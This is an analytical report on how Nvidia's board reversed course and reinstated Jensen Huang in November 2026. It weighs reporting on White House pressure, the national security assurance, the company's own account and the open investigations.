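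Both items addressed risks that the directors could not assess themselves. They could hire lawyers to read Huang's emails, but they had no access to intelligence files or prosecutors' plans. If they brought him back and the Justice Department charged him a month later, Nvidia would lose its chief executive again, and shareholders would ask why the board had not waited for its own investigation. After hearing from Vance, a director who privately wanted Huang back but feared that outcome could vote for him more comfortably, though Vance offered nothing new to a director who objected to Huang's relationships with employees.

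A person familiar with the matter told Madhani and Rugaber that the White House thought Vance had the stature to help board members "overcome their reservations". The same person said Vance "stepped up" his involvement over the weekend, which implies he was already involved. This makes it more plausible that Huang's allies had reached him before Trump gave him the task.

Other accounts give Vance a more independent role. The News International's *JD Vance played key role in Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's reinstatement* (2026) cites a Politico report that Vance worked closely with Trump to push for Huang's return after concluding that there was too little evidence of lawbreaking. The New York Times instead describes Vance as carrying out a request from Trump, who had already made up his mind. Vance could have done both, but the two accounts imply different degrees of influence over the outcome.

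The claims about Vance's role call for some caution because they come from people who had reason to make him look effective on a day when the market was soaring. The News International's headline attributes the claim that he played a key role to White House allies, and Esposito notes that the source who told The Hill about his Silicon Valley relationships was close to Vance. Vance also welcomed the credit, posting a clip on X in which Trump called him "great".

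There is other evidence that Vance was involved. Khanna said Huang told lawmakers that Vance had urged the board to reinstate him. This is useful support because Huang had no reason to exaggerate the White House's influence. He had been telling his own employees that the directors decided for themselves.

In the clip that Vance shared, Trump also said he had been talking to "a lot of people that you interview all the time". He was speaking on a business channel, so he probably meant executives, investors and analysts. This was the closest Trump came to acknowledging that he was listening to people like Huang's allies, though he named none of them and did not say they had changed his mind.

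#### Lutnick and Bessent

Madhani and Rugaber list Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the close advisers who helped persuade the board alongside Vance, but they do not attribute a particular call or argument to either man.

Lutnick's involvement could have mattered a great deal even if he said little, because he headed the agency that licensed Nvidia's exports and was investigating Megaspeed. Hearing from him that Huang was acceptable could have reassured directors, but they might also have wondered how the agency would treat Nvidia if they said no, whether or not he ever hinted at it.

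Bessent, the cabinet's most prominent critic of Nvidia, changed his position the most. As recently as the previous week he had called for a "dramatic shake-up" at the company, and a director who favoured Huang had to expect trouble from the Treasury until Bessent joined the effort to bring Huang back. Bessent may have received new information about Huang, but he more likely fell into line once Trump had decided. His complaints had been about compliance failures across the company, and nothing made public that week showed that Nvidia had fixed them.

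Stanciuc, citing the New York Times, writes that only a handful of top government officials knew about the talks. Secrecy reduced the risk of a leak that might have moved Nvidia's shares or embarrassed the directors, but it also gave officials who worried about Huang less chance to object. The talks also excluded Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia at the time and would lose the top job if Huang returned.

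## The company's account: the directors decided on their own

Nvidia's directors presented the decision as their own, while the White House credited Trump with persuading them. In the press release that announced Huang's return on 23 November, the directors credited the government with answering one question, whether he was a national security risk. Huang told employees much the same the next day.

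### The announcement of 23 November

The board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang, who had given up his seat on 12 November and so did not vote. The directors had also accepted his resignation unanimously, which means that within 11 days each of them either changed position or went along with colleagues who had. Directors often vote together once an argument is over, so the result is weak evidence of how willing each of them was.

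According to Nvidia, the vote followed "a series of discussions and meetings with Mr. Huang", which left the directors satisfied about his "candor and ability to lead". Few people had questioned his ability, but his candor was a problem. Wired reported that Huang had lied to the board about his relationship with Alice Huang, as Harrison Dupré (2026) notes in *Jensen Huang Says That “No Story Has Been More Tortured” than His*. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang talks succession, Trump, and therapy in his first all-hands meeting* (2026) says the directors raised concerns about both his candor and his conduct before accepting his resignation. A board depends on its chief executive for most of what it knows about the company, so the directors had to be able to trust him. The only reason they gave for trusting him again was their conversations with him.

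In the next sentence, Nvidia wrote that the board had "received input from senior levels of the United States government" and that, "based on that input", it was confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk. Nvidia thus described the officials' input as being only about security. It did not suggest that they vouched for Huang's honesty or leadership, or asked the directors to take him back. The officials' input was also the only basis Nvidia gave for the board's confidence, as the directors cited no findings from their own lawyers' investigation.

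"Input" could mean a careful answer to a question from the board's lawyers or a phone call from the president. According to Mollman, Semafor reported that Trump dialed into a board meeting to argue for Huang's return. Mollman also points out that Nvidia neither named the officials nor explained what information they had relied on.

Their identity matters because senior people in the government disagreed about how safe things were. Ten days after the announcement, Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee. At that hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Senator Tim Scott, said that national security "was jeopardized" and was "still being jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott was talking mainly about chips reaching China, not about whether Huang should have his job, but he clearly did not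 share the board's confidence.

Nvidia's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) seems to add nothing on this point. *Trump Gave Nvidia's Board The National Security ‘Assurance' It Needed* (Shalev, 2026) quotes the same phrase from it about input from senior levels of government. Lawyers usually check such filings word by word because investors can sue over a misleading one, so Nvidia probably chose "input" carefully.

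Jones, the only director quoted in the announcement, called Huang "the right person to lead NVIDIA" and said his return was in the best interests of stockholders, employees, partners and customers. He did not mention the code of conduct or the board's refusal six days earlier.

In his own statement, Huang thanked the board for its "confidence and deliberation". He also thanked Jones, Kress, employees, shareholders, partners and "leaders across the industry", which could include the allies who had lobbied for him. He did not thank anyone in government, though Trump claimed credit on television that same day. Thanking the president would have made it harder to present the decision as the board's.

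### The conditions of Huang's return

Nvidia announced several safeguards with the reinstatement, though it did not call them conditions and most were already in place. The independent directors' investigation, which began on 8 November, will "proceed to conclusion", and Huang promised to cooperate with it. Jones remains chair. The new committee on national security and export controls is hiring lawyers with national security experience, who will bring in their own expert advisers.

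The main addition is a chief compliance officer, who makes sure that the company follows the law and its own rules. Nvidia has never had one, as Rogelberg (2026) notes in *Trump’s 'assurance' to Nvidia’s board over national security*, although it paid the SEC $5.5 million in 2022 over inadequate disclosures about how cryptocurrency mining had lifted its sales. The new officer will report to the board's Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee. This is sensible, because an officer who reported to Huang would have to police the person who set the officer's own pay. But Nvidia was still starting its search for the officer when Huang returned.

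Keeping Jones as chair may matter more in the short run, because it gives the directors a leader other than the chief executive. How much this helps depends on whether Jones is willing to oppose Huang, and he has just declared "every confidence" in him.

The announcement puts no limits on Huang's authority. The directors could have kept him out of decisions about sales to China, for example, or out of dealings with Megaspeed's former business partners, until the investigators had finished. Nvidia also did not explain what would happen if the investigators found serious wrongdoing, or whether the security and trade compliance teams, which had been reporting to Kress on daily operations, would now report to Huang.

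The investigation is also narrower than the scandal. Nvidia describes it as a response to reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang, and does not mention his relationships with employees, which did more to end his first tenure. The lawyers may look into those relationships anyway, but the company has not promised that they will.

### Huang's meeting with employees

On Tuesday 24 November, Huang spoke to Nvidia's employees for about an hour and took no questions, according to *‘I made some terrible mistakes’: Huang apologises to Nvidia staff* (Dina, 2026). The journalist Marisa Kabas listened to audio of the meeting and published Huang's remarks in *TRANSCRIPT* (2026).

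After apologising, Huang said, "Where I crossed the line is I violated our company's code of conduct." He had written parts of the code himself. He said he had resigned because of this violation and added, "I would have asked that of you." The day before, Rogelberg had written that it was unclear which scandal Huang had resigned over. Huang's reason matches the one Jones had given investors.

Huang then asked why, in that case, he was back, and answered that the directors had "deeply contemplated and evaluated the situation". Dina, relaying the New York Times, quotes him as saying they had "gathered facts". TechSpot reports that he denied that senior government officials were responsible for his return and said the decision belonged to the directors.

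Huang was scornful of other explanations. *Jensen Huang denies special government treatment at first Nvidia all-hands since return* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes him on the rumour that "apparently I'm a tech bro, and therefore I'm back". Huang said he was not above the law or the code of conduct. He also called the idea that he was back because Trump had pressured the board "completely untrue".

Reporters understood this denial differently. Harrison Dupré took Huang to mean that the president had nothing to do with his return. If Huang meant that, he was wrong, because the White House had confirmed Trump's involvement and Nvidia had announced that it relied on the government's input. In Dina's version, Huang denied only that Trump's pressure caused his return. That could be true even if Trump pressed the directors hard, as long as they would have brought Huang back anyway.

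The denials that reporters quoted concern Trump, though TechSpot's paraphrase about senior officials would also cover Vance. Khanna says Huang told lawmakers a week later that Vance had urged the board to reinstate him. Even the broader denial is compatible with that, since directors can listen to a vice president and still make up their own minds. But employees who heard only the denials would have had a poor idea of what happened that weekend.

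Huang is also a limited witness to the directors' reasons. He was not on the board when it voted. He knew what the directors had asked him, but he could only have learned second-hand what they said to one another or to the White House. He also had an obvious interest in employees believing that he had won his job back on merit.

He did not otherwise distance himself from Trump. According to TechSpot, he told staff he would advise the president on policy and would do the same for a future president.

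#### The standard for everyone else

Huang said violations of the code "won't be tolerated", but that Nvidia would not necessarily dismiss an employee immediately for one. Managers would look at the facts and circumstances and decide what was best for the company and its employees. By his account, the directors had treated him the same way.

Judging each case on its facts is a reasonable policy that many companies follow, but Huang did not explain which facts had counted in his favour. If the deciding one was that Nvidia's shares had collapsed without him, no other employee could benefit from it. *Jensen Huang’s Leaked Private Remarks Are Absolutely Stunning in Their Hypocrisy* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the technology writer Mike Masnick joking that the board would forgive an ethics violation if punishing it hurt the stock price, and that this applied only to Huang.

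Some employees had objected before he returned. Tangermann repeats messages that Wired obtained from an internal platform, where one employee wrote, "If Jensen comes back, I'm not doing any HR trainings ever again." Others were plainly glad to see him, and someone in the audience shouted "I love you!" as he began.

Huang himself offered to accept more scrutiny. He said that human resources would send the board monthly feedback about him, and that he would undergo a 360-degree review, in which colleagues at every level assess a manager. He admitted that when he goes too far with people, "it belittles them, it disempowers them". These promises address his management style, and the monthly reports might alert the directors to a future complaint sooner. But employees would have to trust that criticising the chief executive was safe.

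### The case that the directors used their own judgement

A board can ask the government a factual question and still make its own decision. Defence contractors do something similar whenever they hire for classified work. The government decides whether a person may see classified material, and the contractor decides whether to employ that person. Hiring someone after the clearance comes through is still the contractor's choice, because clearance doesn't make anyone good at the job. Nvidia's directors could not see intelligence files, so deciding on Huang's return without consulting the people who could would have been odd, and perhaps reckless.

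Trump's own words give this account some support. He said the directors had asked for the assurance, which suggests they thought the decision was still open. The directors had also shown they could say no when they ruled out Huang's return a day after Trump said he would not mind it.

The directors also had their own reasons to reconsider. They knew Huang far better than any official did, and they were responsible for a company whose value had fallen steeply. Any director who had wanted him back but feared an indictment could sensibly change their vote once officials had reassured them. In that case, the government would have removed an obstacle to something those directors already wanted.

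### What the account leaves unexplained

The main gap in the company's account concerns Huang's conduct. He and Jones both said he had left because he broke the company's rules, and the government's input had no bearing on that. The directors must therefore have decided that the violation no longer ruled him out, or that it mattered less than they had thought on 17 November. Huang had apologised in writing before that date, and Nvidia did not disclose what he told the directors afterwards that changed their minds.

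The speed of the decision is also hard to explain, because Jones had promised on 17 November not to rush the choice of a chief executive. The announcement does not mention the search he had described. Kress could have stayed in charge until the investigators reported, and Huang told employees that the company could run "autonomously" without him, "and you saw it". If he was right, the directors did not need to hurry. They may have feared further losses for shareholders, but they did not give that as a reason.

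The comparison with a security clearance is also weak because the officials who grant clearances do not normally care whom a contractor hires. Trump was publicly asking for Huang's return while his administration answered the board's question. The directors were hearing from people who wanted a particular result, and if Trump himself telephoned them, they would have had difficulty separating the facts from the recommendation.

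Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado who studies corporate governance, doubts that the directors had much left to decide after they received the assurance. She told Rogelberg that Huang's return became "inevitable" once the board was no longer "legally vulnerable". Lipton did not witness the board's deliberations, and an assurance about national security cannot protect directors from every lawsuit. But if she is right, the directors had held back more from fear of liability than from disapproval of Huang's conduct, which differs from what Jones told investors.

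The board's minutes and its correspondence with officials could settle much of this. At the hearing on 3 December, Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all documents relating to the matters before the committee, "no matter how tangential" the company thought them. The hearing was about export controls, so it is uncertain whether the demand will cover the board's dealings with the White House.

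## What changed the directors' minds between 17 and 22 November

Jones ruled out Huang's return on Tuesday 17 November, and the directors voted for it on Sunday 22 November, so whatever changed their minds must have reached them between those dates. By the 17th Huang had apologised, his allies had been lobbying for days and Elon Musk had signed the petition, but the board still refused. None of these is therefore likely to explain the reversal on its own.

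The directors' refusal seems to have been sincere. Kress told CNBC that week that "the board has determined that they will not reinstate Jensen", a firmer statement than Jones's remark about what the directors intended. If the directors had been planning his return, they would have misled investors and the woman they had put in charge, for no obvious benefit.

### The order of events

Trump decided late that week to do what he could for Huang, and officials spent the weekend contacting directors. Raw Story's *Nvidia's own execs were kept in the dark* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the directors, under pressure from Trump, decided on Sunday afternoon to bring Huang back, and that the plan came together in "mere hours". *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting and Chastised Them* (Tangermann, 2026) places the unanimous vote on Sunday evening.

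Both can be right, since boards often reach an understanding before they vote. The time difference may also explain part of the discrepancy, because it is still late afternoon at Nvidia's headquarters in California when people in Washington are finishing dinner.

The New York Times reported that the board told the administration on Sunday night that it would announce Huang's return before markets opened. This suggests that no official was on the call for the vote, regardless of what officials had said to the directors earlier. The announcement came shortly before trading began on Monday, and Trump was "thrilled" that nobody had leaked the news.

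Kress and other senior executives took no part in the decision. The news surprised even the most senior of them, according to CNA's *Inside the ‘war room’ that lobbied Donald Trump* (2026). The White House therefore probably knew who would run Nvidia before most of the company's senior executives did.

The directors had decent reasons to leave Kress out: she stood to lose the top job, and a leak could have moved the share price sharply. But she knew better than anyone how Nvidia was coping without Huang, and directors who were unsure whether the business needed him back would have wanted to ask her. That they didn't suggests they were worried about something other than day-to-day operations that Sunday.

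### Trump's reported call

Semafor reported on Monday that Trump had dialled into a board meeting to argue for Huang. It is unclear how many people told Semafor this, because Mollman attributes the report to one person familiar with the matter, while Raw Story's *White House brags about Trump's meddling* (2026) refers to "people familiar". Raw Story also says the call came hours before the vote.

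Other outlets seem to confirm the call but may add little. *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026) reports that Trump told CNBC he had called into the meeting on Sunday night. A video with CBS News' *Trump and tech leaders cheer Jensen Huang's Nvidia return* (2026) has a similar label. Yet Trump was much less definite in the interview passages quoted in Talking Points Memo's *JD Vance’s Role in the Nvidia Affair Revealed in Closed Door Testimony* (2026). He said he "spoke to them", but when pressed on whether he had personally got on the phone, he answered, "I don't want to say."

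Basu (2026), in *Nvidia's one-man board*, also reports that Trump joined Sunday's meeting by phone. The source he cites told Axios that Trump pushed harder for the reinstatement than Huang did, but didn't say how Trump reached the directors. So Semafor's source or sources remain the clearest evidence that Trump addressed a meeting.

Given a chance to deny the story, the White House communications director told Semafor that Trump was "totally involved", which neither confirms nor rules out a call. Huang's denial to employees the next day doesn't contradict Semafor either, because he denied only that Trump's pressure brought him back.

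Trump probably spoke to at least one director, because he said so and nobody has disputed it. Whether he spoke to all of them together is less certain. He usually enjoys taking credit, so it is odd that he claimed to have convinced the board but refused to describe the conversation. He may have been following legal advice, or someone else may have done most of the talking.

The call's effect also depends on its timing. If the directors had settled the question by Sunday afternoon, a call that night came too late to change their minds, though it might have discouraged anyone having second thoughts before the vote. An earlier call could have been decisive. Semafor's "hours before" fits either possibility.

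### Khanna's account of a call from Vance

On 1 December Huang answered questions from members of two House committees in a closed-door, transcribed interview. That evening Ro Khanna told CNN that the "biggest thing" Huang had revealed was that Vance himself had called the directors to reassure them and persuade them to take Huang back. Khanna said he had not known this.

Khanna heard the story directly from Huang, but Huang had been off the board since 12 November and was probably not on the call. Huang presumably learned of it from Vance, who spoke to him that weekend, or from a director, so the story had passed through at least two people before viewers heard it. Khanna is also a Democrat who said in the same interview that Vance "has a lot to answer for", so he had a motive to make the call sound important.

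Lotz, Talking Points Memo and Yee (2026), in *Jensen Huang Reveals That Vance, Not Trump, Made Call to Nvidia Board*, all rely on Khanna's appearance on CNN, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Neither the White House nor Vance's office responded to Lotz's request for comment.

Yee's headline goes further than Khanna's words. Khanna said that Vance made a call, which doesn't mean that Trump didn't. In Lotz's report, Khanna expressly ruled out Trump only as the person who had asked Huang to donate to the White House ballroom.

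Both calls could easily have happened. The administration had a whole weekend, and the Wall Street Journal described the president, the vice president and others all passing assurances to board members. Vance may also have been the person who "represented" Trump at the board, in which case Trump could truthfully say that he had spoken to the directors "directly and indirectly". Semafor's source may then have known about a separate call or confused the two men's roles. Confusion seems less likely than two calls, since someone who knew about the meeting would probably remember whether the president was on the phone.

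#### The transcript

The committee chairmen, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, released the transcript of Huang's testimony on Friday 4 December. Bower (2026) notes in *What Jensen Huang Told Congress Behind Closed Doors* that Huang was under oath. His testimony is therefore better evidence than anything he told employees, whom he could mislead without committing a crime.

It has limits as evidence, however. NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) reports that the transcript runs to 253 pages from nearly 12 hours of questioning. A truthful witness can forget many things over that time, especially with lawyers warning him not to guess, but 138 lapses is a lot for an executive who read priority emails from staff across a large company. CBS News' *House lawmakers release Jensen Huang transcript from interview with Nvidia CEO* (2026) reports that the members who questioned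 him were not satisfied.

The transcript also shows that White House officials exchanged emails and phone calls with Huang's attorneys before he appeared in Congress. Political Wire's *White House Lawyers Provided 'Guidance' to Huang's Team* (2026) quotes Politico on this. Such contact can be innocent, because a president's lawyers often want to protect confidential conversations that a witness might describe. Still, Huang was not a wholly independent witness to what the White House had done for him. His remark about Vance is more believable than a denial would have been, because it gave Democrats something to attack.

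### The share price

Many people assumed that the directors simply gave in to the stock market. The timing partly supports this, although Nvidia's troubles had started before Huang left.

AI shares had already fallen sharply on 5 November, a week before Jensen Huang resigned, so his absence cannot have caused that fall. The scandal may have contributed, since the reports about Alice Huang had begun by then.

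| Date | Event | Nvidia shares | Wider market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Huang resigns | About $600 billion of market value lost that week by the previous evening | |
| 17 November | Board rules out his return | Roughly $155 to $160, then up 4.5% in late trading | |
| 20 November | Last trading day before the vote | About $126 | Technology-heavy Nasdaq index's gains for 2026 gone |
| 23 November | Reinstatement | Up about 31%, to roughly $165 | S&P 500 up 4.7% |
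| 24 November | Huang addresses employees | Down 5.86%, to $155.38 | Nasdaq 100 down 1.99% |

The prices for 17, 20 and 23 November are estimates. Those for the 20th and 23rd are calculated from the closing price Dina gives for the 24th and the percentage changes it gives for the 23rd and 24th. The price for the 17th is Nvidia's market value of about $3.8 trillion divided by its roughly 24 billion shares. The shares were up about 34% during the day on Monday but closed with a smaller gain.

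On these figures, Nvidia lost about a fifth of its value, or more than $700 billion, in the three trading days after the board refused to take Huang back. By Friday the directors would have found it much harder to believe that investors would accept Nvidia without him. The drop in value was probably the most important change before officials began their weekend of phone calls.

Nvidia's falling share price alone is too simple an explanation for the directors' change of mind. Dina, citing Bloomberg, writes that the company's market value on 24 November was still close to $2 trillion below its October peak. The shares were by then back at roughly their level of 17 November, so Nvidia had already lost nearly that much when the directors refused.

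But the directors may have interpreted the later losses differently. While Huang was still chief executive, each new story about him hurt the shares, and a director could hope that removing him would stop the damage. The shares then fell again after his removal, while the board was insisting that he would not return. A director could reasonably conclude that his absence was now the problem, even if a nervous market and the criminal investigation of Megaspeed accounted for part of the fall.

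Monday's jump supports that reading, but the directors could not have known about it when they voted. Tuesday's fall shows that investors had many other worries. The rival chipmaker AMD lost nearly 9%, and the cloud companies Nebius and CoreWeave, which depend on Nvidia's chips, lost around 11% each. Huang's return did not end the AI sell-off, though on Monday it helped Wall Street recover more than half of the previous week's losses, according to Basu.

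The market's fall also affected the directors indirectly, through Trump. Curi and colleagues report that it prompted him and his allies in the administration to push for Huang, and one of their sources called Huang "too big to fail" for the economy. Trump later said the fall had made the directors easier to convince.

### Shareholders, customers and other candidates

The Information's *How Trump Put Jensen Huang Back in Charge of Nvidia* says that shareholders and thousands of employees "clamored" for Huang's return for days, but it credits Trump with setting the stage for the comeback.

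Shareholder pressure is plausible, given the losses, but hard to measure. A fund manager with 5% of the votes can oppose a director's re-election, and so matters far more to that director than a small investor who complains on social media. Accounts of the campaign do not identify a holder of that size who demanded Huang's return. The closest example is the open letter from Gavin Baker and Brad Gerstner, whose firms' holdings that month are unknown.

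Large shareholders often phone directors privately instead of speaking in public, so the absence of names proves little. Selling shares also puts pressure on directors, and the investors who sold that week showed their opinion of Nvidia without writing to anyone.

There is even less evidence that customers changed the directors' minds. Musk is a customer, but he had backed the petition before the directors refused, so his support was not new. The frontier labs are also customers, though even Huang's ally had not counted them among his supporters.

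The board's search for someone else may have mattered more. Raw Story, citing Bloomberg, reported that some candidates had pulled out before the directors chose Huang. A good candidate had reason to hesitate, because the new chief executive would have taken over a company under federal scrutiny while the president wanted its popular founder back. Each withdrawal would have left the directors with a weaker alternative to Huang, and Trump's public remarks may have caused some of the withdrawals.

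That left Kress, whom the directors had trusted enough to put in charge. Trump told the New York Times that investors had lost confidence in her and that she "gave a rough interview" on CNBC. But he had good reason to criticize the alternative to Huang, and her sales forecast had pleased investors days earlier. There is no sign that the directors shared his opinion, but they would have seen the same share price he did.

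Nvidia was also due to hold its annual developer conference in Washington the following week, which would have been the first without Huang. Opening it with an interim chief executive, in the city where officials were investigating the company, would have been awkward. The conference gave the directors a reason to settle the matter soon, but it does little to explain why they settled it on a Sunday.

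### How far the causes can be separated

Stock markets were closed from Friday evening until after the vote, so the directors learned little new about Nvidia's share price that weekend beyond whatever the futures market showed on Sunday evening. They did receive a series of calls from Washington and, by the company's account, heard Huang's answers to their questions. The sell-off probably made them willing to reconsider, but something they heard over the weekend explains the timing of their decision.

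The directors may also have hurried because they feared another bad day of trading on Monday, and they announced the decision before the market opened. That fear could explain the rest of their hurry even if nobody threatened them.

The directors' talks with Huang are the hardest influence to assess. Nvidia described a series of discussions and meetings, which is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's report that the plan came together within hours. The talks may have started earlier in the week, as a precaution or because some directors already regretted the refusal. If so, the board was moving towards Huang before Trump's push began, and the company's account is much stronger. But Nvidia gave no dates. Talks held only on Saturday and Sunday would have given the directors little time to check what Huang told them, and he had reportedly lied to them before.

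The effects of the security assurance and the political pressure are almost impossible to separate, because both came from the same officials in the same 48 hours. A director who heard Vance say that Huang was not a security threat also learned that the vice president cared enough to call. The assurance was probably necessary, since the directors asked for it and relied on it in their announcement.

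But the same assurance might not have been enough from an official who did not care who ran Nvidia. Suppose Trump had kept quiet and a career lawyer at the Justice Department had written to the board on Friday that prosecutors had no evidence against Huang. The directors would have lost their best legal reason for refusing to reinstate him, and would still have faced a loss of $700 billion. They might well have taken him back, but probably some weeks later, once they had the investigators' findings, and perhaps with limits on his role.

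On that view, Trump and Vance made Huang's return faster and less conditional, and it may not have been possible without them. Basu quotes Trump saying on CNBC that the board "decided to do what we wanted them to do". Huang could accept that the board made the decision, and there is little evidence against Trump's claim that it did what "we wanted".

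## What the assurance on national security rested on

Officials put together the assurance in a single weekend, and Nvidia's directors relied on it. Nobody in government had opened an investigation into Huang himself, and several investigations involving Nvidia were unfinished.

### What the directors asked and what officials told them

Vance, acting as Trump's messenger, sought statements for the directors that the administration did not see Huang as a threat and that he was not facing criminal charges. Trump told CNBC that officials had ruled out a national security problem "after a lot of research", according to a Reuters report published by Ya Libnan, *Trump assured Nvidia that Jensen Huang posed no national security threat* (2026).

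Trump said he had first checked with Attorney General Todd Blanche and the intelligence chief, Jay Clayton. Blanche has since answered questions about his role several times, but Clayton's is still unclear. When CNBC asked what the CIA had said, Trump replied, "I have clearance", and added that he wouldn't have done the deal without it. He apparently meant that the agencies had no objection. He did not say what they had concluded, or how firmly.

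His qualifier, "at least with everything we know", was fair, since no official can vouch for what he doesn't know. But it means the value of the assurance depends on how thoroughly officials had looked.

The claim also grew stronger as it was repeated. Blanche told Trump and Vance that he had no evidence that Huang posed a risk. Trump presented this as exoneration, and Nvidia announced that its board was confident Huang's return posed no risk. Blanche's statement described what was in the government's files, and it supports Nvidia's judgement about Huang only if somebody had looked for evidence against him.

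Nothing Trump said on CNBC amounts to a guarantee that the board would be exempt from liability, although Rogelberg took him to be referring to one.

### How Blanche reached his conclusion

Reuters gives the best account of Blanche's reasoning. In *US Justice Department did not open probe into Jensen Huang before reinstatement*, Rosenzweig-Ziff, Banco and colleagues (2026) cite three people familiar with the matter who said the department never formally investigated Huang before Trump pushed for his return. Blanche relied instead on two open investigations of Nvidia's customers, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro Computer, which the department suspects of smuggling advanced chips to China. Two of the sources said those investigations had found no evidence that Huang was acting as China's agent or had knowingly transferred sensitive technology or information. That conclusion could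 change as the investigations continued.

This is real evidence in Jensen Huang's favour, because investigators who trace billions of dollars' worth of chips through a customer's books might well find an incriminating email from the supplier's chief executive if one existed. But a smuggling investigation is designed to establish where servers went and who lied about it. It could easily miss a conversation in which Jensen Huang told Alice Huang, the businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China, about a future product or what he had heard at the White House.

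Nvidia cooperated with both investigations, and the documents, interviews and data it provided helped officials reach their conclusion. The board then relied on that conclusion when deciding whether to reinstate Huang. Prosecutors had other sources and could check what the company gave them, so the reasoning wasn't entirely circular, but the directors had less independent information than they may have thought.

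A counterintelligence investigation would have been the more direct way to answer the board's question, because it aims to find and stop foreign spying whether or not investigators can build a criminal case. Reuters found that US spy agencies had gathered information on Alice Huang but had not opened a counterintelligence investigation of Jensen Huang. Two people familiar with the information-gathering said the government had no details that would justify one.

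Steve Cash, a former CIA officer who leads an association of former national security officials, called the lack of any reported formal investigation into the security allegations "alarming, if unsurprising". His alarm is reasonable if officials had grounds to investigate and chose not to. If they had no grounds, they were right not to investigate Huang, but they should have told the board that they had not done so.

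The administration's public explanations have been inconsistent. Trump spoke of "a very thorough investigation". Two days later, Vance said that justice and national security officials had told him Huang was not under investigation, according to EconoTimes' *Vance Says Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Was Not Investigated by Justice Department* (2026). Trump may have meant the investigations of Nvidia's customers, but those could not clear Huang because they were not investigations of him.

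On 24 November, Blanche said federal agencies had a "collective consensus" that the alleged affair had created no national security risk (Gooding, *DOJ Pressed on Trump’s Claim Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Was ‘Exonerated’*). Asked whether his department had investigated Huang, he answered, "For what?" and said he didn't understand the question. He repeatedly declined to explain how the administration had decided that Huang was not a threat. The New York Times had reported that Trump went ahead despite concerns inside his national security agencies, so either those concerns had faded by the weekend or the consensus was less complete than Blanche suggested.

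### Rubio's memo and the reported contact with Chinese intelligence

Six months earlier, in the spring, Secretary of State Marco Rubio oversaw the drafting of a highly classified memo warning top officials that Huang was "in a close relationship with a Chinese spy", in the words of the New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *Rubio Flagged Nvidia CEO’s Ties to Chinese Spy* (2026). Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop* that the memo drew on surveillance of Alice Huang and on the smuggling investigation into Megaspeed, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was among its recipients.

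The memo circulated before Trump's trip to China on 13–15 May. Rubio also warned the president aboard Air Force One, shortly before Huang joined the delegation at a refuelling stop in Anchorage. Trump said on 9 November that intelligence officials might have shown him the memo but that he didn't recall it. "Certainly, it didn't make much of an impact on me," he said. He has not said that he reread it before the weekend of 21 November.

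Rubio and Blanche both drew on the Megaspeed investigation, and they may not have disagreed about the facts. Rubio was warning about a relationship that Chinese intelligence could exploit, while Blanche was reporting that he had no proof of a crime or a threat. Both could have been right, because a chief executive can be in a dangerous position without having broken any law. If so, the directors would have needed to hear from both of them.

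Secretary of State Rubio's memo may have overstated the case. Hindustan Times' *Marco Rubio's memo presented CIA report on Jensen Huang in stronger terms* (2026) relays a report that the memo went further than the CIA material behind it. Attorney General Blanche has since distanced himself from the central claim, which the memo had reportedly treated as established. "I don't even know that she is a spy," he said on 6 December, according to the CBS News transcript of *Face the Nation*, and he warned against assuming it.

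On 22 November, the day the directors voted, The New York Times reported that she had been in contact with an official of China's Ministry of State Security for more than a year during the affair. Trump played this down on CNBC and said he had not asked Xi Jinping whether she was a spy. Asking would have achieved little, because Xi was unlikely to say yes.

Prolonged contact with an intelligence official is more suspicious than a chance meeting, though businesspeople who work in China may have trouble avoiding such officials. Reuters has not been able to reach Alice Huang or confirm her links to Chinese intelligence. If the report is right, it suggests that the government still had a good deal to learn about her when it vouched for Jensen Huang. It does not show that he knew about the contact or that she passed on anything he told her.

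### The investigations still open

The directors voted while at least six inquiries were under way.

| Body | Subject | Status on 22 November |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Reports that Huang had an affair with a spy | "Looking into" them, in Blanche's words, with no conclusions |
| Justice Department, with the Commerce Department on Megaspeed | Suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips to China by customers | Active criminal investigations |
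| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Nvidia's accounting and its disclosures about chip sales in Asia | Reportedly open |
| House committees | Huang's link to a suspected Chinese agent, and the approval of chip exports | Awaiting his testimony |
| Nvidia's independent directors | Whether a foreign intelligence effort targeted Huang | Outside lawyers at work since 10 November |
| Justice Department antitrust staff | Nvidia's business deals | Under review, and unrelated to Huang's conduct |

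The SEC brings civil cases, so a statement that Huang faced no criminal charges had no bearing on its inquiry. The House committees wanted to question him in mid-November but did not until 1 December, so the directors voted before he answered questions under oath.

Nvidia's own investigation is the most awkward for the board. *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'* (Ma, 2026) reports that the company delayed filing its quarterly results with the SEC while it examined whether Huang's relationship with the suspected spy had led to any violation of US law. The directors were therefore willing to reinstate him before the company could answer a question important enough to delay a filing.

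On 6 December, Blanche told CBS that the criminal investigations were "not investigations into Nvidia". *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia 'because of who they are', not crimes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told ABC the same day that there were "investigations going into his [Huang's] company", though because of "who they are" and whom they deal with, not because of possible crimes. He probably meant that Nvidia was a witness. The suspects allegedly smuggled its chips, so investigators need its records.

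He also said that Nvidia was not a target. The Justice Department's manual for prosecutors defines a "target" as someone they have substantial evidence against and expect to charge, and a "subject" as someone whose conduct falls within an investigation. A subject is therefore still under scrutiny and can become a target if new evidence arrives.

### Why "no charges" does not mean "cleared"

Prosecutors had not cleared Huang in the ordinary sense of having looked hard and found nothing. They had not formally investigated him, and their investigations of Nvidia's customers could still produce evidence that helped or hurt him.

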